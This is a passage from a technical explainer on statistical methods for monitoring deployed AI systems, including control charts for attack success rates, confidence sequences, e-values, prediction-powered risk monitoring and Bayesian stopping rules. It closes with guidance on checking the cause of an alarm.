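| Rate stays at 9.2% | 232 | about 350 |
| Rate rises to 13.8% | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Rate doubles to 18.4% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The delays include the round with the alarm and assume that the CUSUM total is zero when the rate changes. A doubling is more than three standard errors here, so the two charts detect it equally fast. The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and detects the smaller rise sooner. A lower *k* would make it more sensitive to small rises, but *h* would have to increase to keep false alarms rare.

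The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also uses past rounds, but lets their influence fade:

E(t) = λ × new result + (1 − λ) × E(t − 1)

In the long run, the standard deviation of the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is that of a single round multiplied by √(λ / (2 − λ)). With λ = 0.3, this is 1.2 points, so the upper limit is 12.8%. Starting from 9.2%, two rounds at 18% would raise the average to 11.8% and then 13.7%, triggering the alarm in the second round. A Kalman filter for a drifting level uses the same formula for the average once its weight has settled, but the EWMA chart calculates its limits on the assumption that the true rate has not changed.

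All three charts assume that attacks are independent. In the earlier example, 20 prompts tried five times each had an effective sample size of 33, so the upper Shewhart limit should be about 24% instead of 18%.

### When the baseline is wrong

As NCSS's *P Charts* explains, analysts typically estimate the baseline from an initial series of samples. The example's baseline comes from 600 attacks and has a standard error of 1.2 points. An error of that size has a large effect on the false alarm rate, because the probability of an extreme result changes quickly with the true rate:

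| True rate when the limit is 18 successes | Average rounds between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 8.0% | about 1,070 |
| 9.2% | 232 |
| 10.4% | 69 |

If the developer had calculated the baseline from only the first three rounds, with 12, 9 and 14 successes, it would have been 11.7%, and an alarm would have required 22 successes. The average delay in detecting a rise from 9.2% to 18.4% would then have been 4.8 rounds instead of 1.7.

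The best remedy is a larger test before monitoring starts. With 2,400 attacks, the standard error of the baseline would be half as large. Developers can also add later rounds to the baseline, but then a slow deterioration raises the baseline along with the results. They should at least stop updating the baseline once the CUSUM total starts to build up.

### Gaps between rare incidents

Monthly counts work poorly for rare incidents. If a serious incident happens every 60 days on average, about 60% of months have none, and most of the rest have one. A gap chart tracks the time between incidents instead. Under the Poisson model, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, and the probability of a gap shorter than *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/60).

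A single gap contains little information. For a 1% false alarm rate, the limit would be 0.6 days, so the chart would signal only if two incidents happened within about 14 hours of each other. Adding up three successive gaps works better, because the limit for the same false alarm rate would be 26 days.

If incidents became three times as frequent, with an average gap of 20 days, the single-gap chart would take about 670 days to signal, on average. Checking the total after every third gap would take about 415 days and give a third as many false alarms. Both methods are slow because a handful of incidents provides little data. An incident entered late can also split a gap that looked reassuringly long.

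### Intervals that stay valid at every look

An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value on one planned date. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain it:

P(the interval contains the true value at every time t) ≥ 95%

The developer can check the results after every attack and stop or continue at any point, and the guarantee still holds. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) developed versions that need no planned sample size and still narrow towards zero width. They report that these intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

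The choice of formula matters a lot when successes are rare. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest formula in the paper gives a half-width of

0.85 × √( [ln(ln(2t)) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)] / t )

where *t* is the number of attacks and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 600 attacks, this is 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary interval at a rate of 9.2%. Most of the excess comes from assuming the largest variance that yes-or-no data can have, at a rate of 50%. Howard and colleagues themselves recommend other bounds unless simplicity is essential. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) presents a version whose width adapts to the variance of the data, but it relies on a large-sample approximation, which is risky with only a few successes.

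A developer who knows when monitoring will end can have narrower intervals. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, construct intervals that are valid at every look between a chosen start and end. They show that these are continuous versions of designs from clinical trials, where researchers plan a small number of interim analyses. For 1,200 attacks over a year and a rate near 9.2%, the final interval would be:

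- ±1.6 points with one look at the end
- ±2.2 points with twelve planned monthly looks, using a design by Pocock from 1977
- up to about ±3.3 points with unlimited looks, if the width doubles

An e-value is another measure of evidence that allows repeated checks. It is the money held at any moment by a bettor who starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the success rate is at most 9.2%. The odds are fair, so if the claim is true, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer can therefore raise an alarm at €20 and keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

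To bet that the attack success rate has doubled from 9.2% to 18.4%, the developer multiplies the money by 0.184/0.092 = 2 after each successful attack and by 0.816/0.908 = 0.90 after each failure. A round with 18 successes multiplies the money by about 41, which is enough to raise an alarm if it is the first round. A round with 9 successes leaves about 3% of the money. After five rounds with 9 successes each, it would take six rounds with 18 successes each to reach the €20 needed for an alarm.

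The CUSUM solves this by starting again whenever the bettor's money falls below €1. With *k* at 13.4, its total is proportional to the logarithm of the money, which is reset to €1 at each restart. The CUSUM therefore detects a change much faster after a long quiet period, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. Every CUSUM eventually produces a false alarm, and the developer can control only how often this happens.

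### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a confidence sequence with prediction-powered inference, which corrects many labels from a model with a few from people. The system they monitor has a "risk", an average loss such as the share of wrong answers. Before deployment, they calculate an upper bound on the normal risk. At each later step, they update a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. The alarm sounds when

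lower bound on average risk since deployment > upper bound on normal risk + tolerance

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. In most of the experiments this sum was 25%, which is high for a method meant to prevent false alarms.

In the main language model test, Qwen2-VL-2B answered benchmark questions, and harder questions began to appear at step 200. Each step supplied one example with a true label and 15 without. The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the true labels, so the additional labels shortened the delay from 250 steps to 220. The alarm time also depended on the quality of the model that supplied these labels, averaging step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest of five models.

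Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free, and it holds for any pattern of change and any quality of labelling model. But it requires correct labels for a random sample at every step, and a set of examples from before deployment that represents normal conditions. A poor labelling model can still delay the alarm, because the combined estimate has a wider possible range than an estimate from the correct labels alone.

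The method also tracks the average since deployment, so it reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose a system's success rate is 9.2% for a year and then rises to 18.4%. With a tolerance of 3 points, the true average doesn't exceed the threshold until the sixth month after the change, even without sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues chose this target to detect persistent degradation, and they cite other methods for monitoring the current risk.

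glide's simulation shows the same delay. Its monitor uses this approach and gave no false alarm in the 50 weeks without drift, though it ran at 70% confidence, which allows a 30% chance of one. In a second simulation, the hallucination rate began to climb after week 15 and passed the 30% threshold in week 18. The average since the start passed it in week 25, and the monitor signalled in week 38, when the current rate was already about 55%.

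### Bayesian stopping and the dispute over repeated looks

Repeated checks can also save money by showing when a test has collected enough data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough. By default, the 97% interval must be less than 5 percentage points wide. The tool applies this rule to individual prompts and to groups of prompts. A second rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

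Pilditch ran nine full evaluations of about 200 prompts with ten tries each and checked where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the tries and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Three of the nine comparisons between full and shortened runs were inconclusive on their own, but in a pooled analysis the average effect was very close to zero.

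Those results don't cover rates below about 5%, the lowest in the nine evaluations. If the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. This safeguard never took effect in the nine evaluations, and Pilditch tested it separately. In a simple beta model with a uniform prior, the default rule would stop after about 70 attempts without a success, and the safeguard would raise this to about 350. A developer who cares about a rate of 0.1% would need far more attempts.

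Pilditch justifies the approach with the stopping rule principle. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it is the same whether the tester planned 300 attacks or stopped at 300 because the result looked clear. On this view, testers don't need to correct for repeated checks.

Critics reply that Bayesian methods can raise too many false alarms. With a flat prior and plenty of data, a 97.5% posterior probability that the rate rose corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Raising an alarm whenever the probability of either a rise or a fall reaches 97.5% therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 20% over twelve looks, about the same as the ordinary test on pooled data.

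Both sides are right about the mathematics. If the true changes follow the prior, then 97.5% of the alarms raised at a posterior probability of exactly 97.5% are correct, whatever the stopping rule. But a flat prior assigns almost no probability to an exactly unchanged rate, which is the most likely case for a model whose weights stay fixed. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to judge a method by its average performance over the prior or by its performance when the rate has not changed.

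A more realistic prior gives much of the protection against false alarms that critics want. Suppose the rate doubles about once every four years, so the prior probability of a doubling is 1 in 48 in any month, and consider only the rates of 9.2% and 18.4%. A round with 15 successes is 3.7 times as probable after a doubling, which raises the probability of a doubling to 7%. With 18 successes, that probability is 47%, so even a result outside the Shewhart limits is slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a real doubling. This protection depends on the prior being about right. Pilditch also found that the intervals of optstop's model for yes-or-no data contained the true value only about 80% of the time in simulations, instead of 94%, so the posterior can be overconfident.

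### The cost of a missed deterioration

The usual limits are a convention, and they may be wrong for a developer who would much rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem. Suppose each false alarm costs 1 unit in staff time, and each extra month with an undetected doubling costs *M* units. If a doubling happens once every four years, the average yearly cost is roughly

12 × false alarm probability + ¼ × (average detection delay − 1) × M

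The cost of investigating a real deterioration is the same at any threshold, so the formula leaves it out. For a Shewhart chart with a baseline of 9.2%, this gives:

| Successes needed for an alarm | False alarms per year | Extra months before detection | Yearly cost if M = 1 | Yearly cost if M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
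| 20 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

If a missed month is no worse than a false alarm, the conventional limit of 18 successes is best. If it is 20 times as bad, the best limit is 15, even though the probability of a doubling is only 7% when the alarm sounds. The expected loss from waiting another month is 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 times the loss from a false alarm, which is more than the loss from investigating.

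These figures depend on guesses about how often deteriorations happen and how bad their consequences are. The developer should still write the guesses down before monitoring starts, because choosing a conventional limit also implies a judgment about consequences.

A repeat test can reduce both kinds of error. If the developer responds to 15 or more successes by immediately running 100 new attacks, and raises an alarm only if that round also has 15 or more, the false alarm probability falls to 0.16% a month. The probability of detecting a doubling in its first month is 71%, compared with 58% for the single limit of 18. The repeat test adds little work because it is needed in only about 4% of normal months.

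### What to check after an alarm

An alarm shows that the data no longer fit the baseline, but a change in the system may not be the cause. In an earlier example, a less specific judge raised the measured success rate from 9.25% to 14% with no change in the system. That increase would set off an alarm on the CUSUM above after about five rounds, and a repeat test with the same judge would probably confirm the alarm.

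The developer can test the likely causes one at a time. Rescoring old, human-labelled responses shows whether the judge has changed. Running the new attacks on the old version of the system shows whether they are more effective than earlier ones. If the old version still resists them, the developer can undo changes to filters and settings one by one to find the cause. For a hosted model whose old version is no longer available, the cause may remain unknown.

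In an incident series, the developer also needs data on use and reporting, because a change in either can set off the same alarm.
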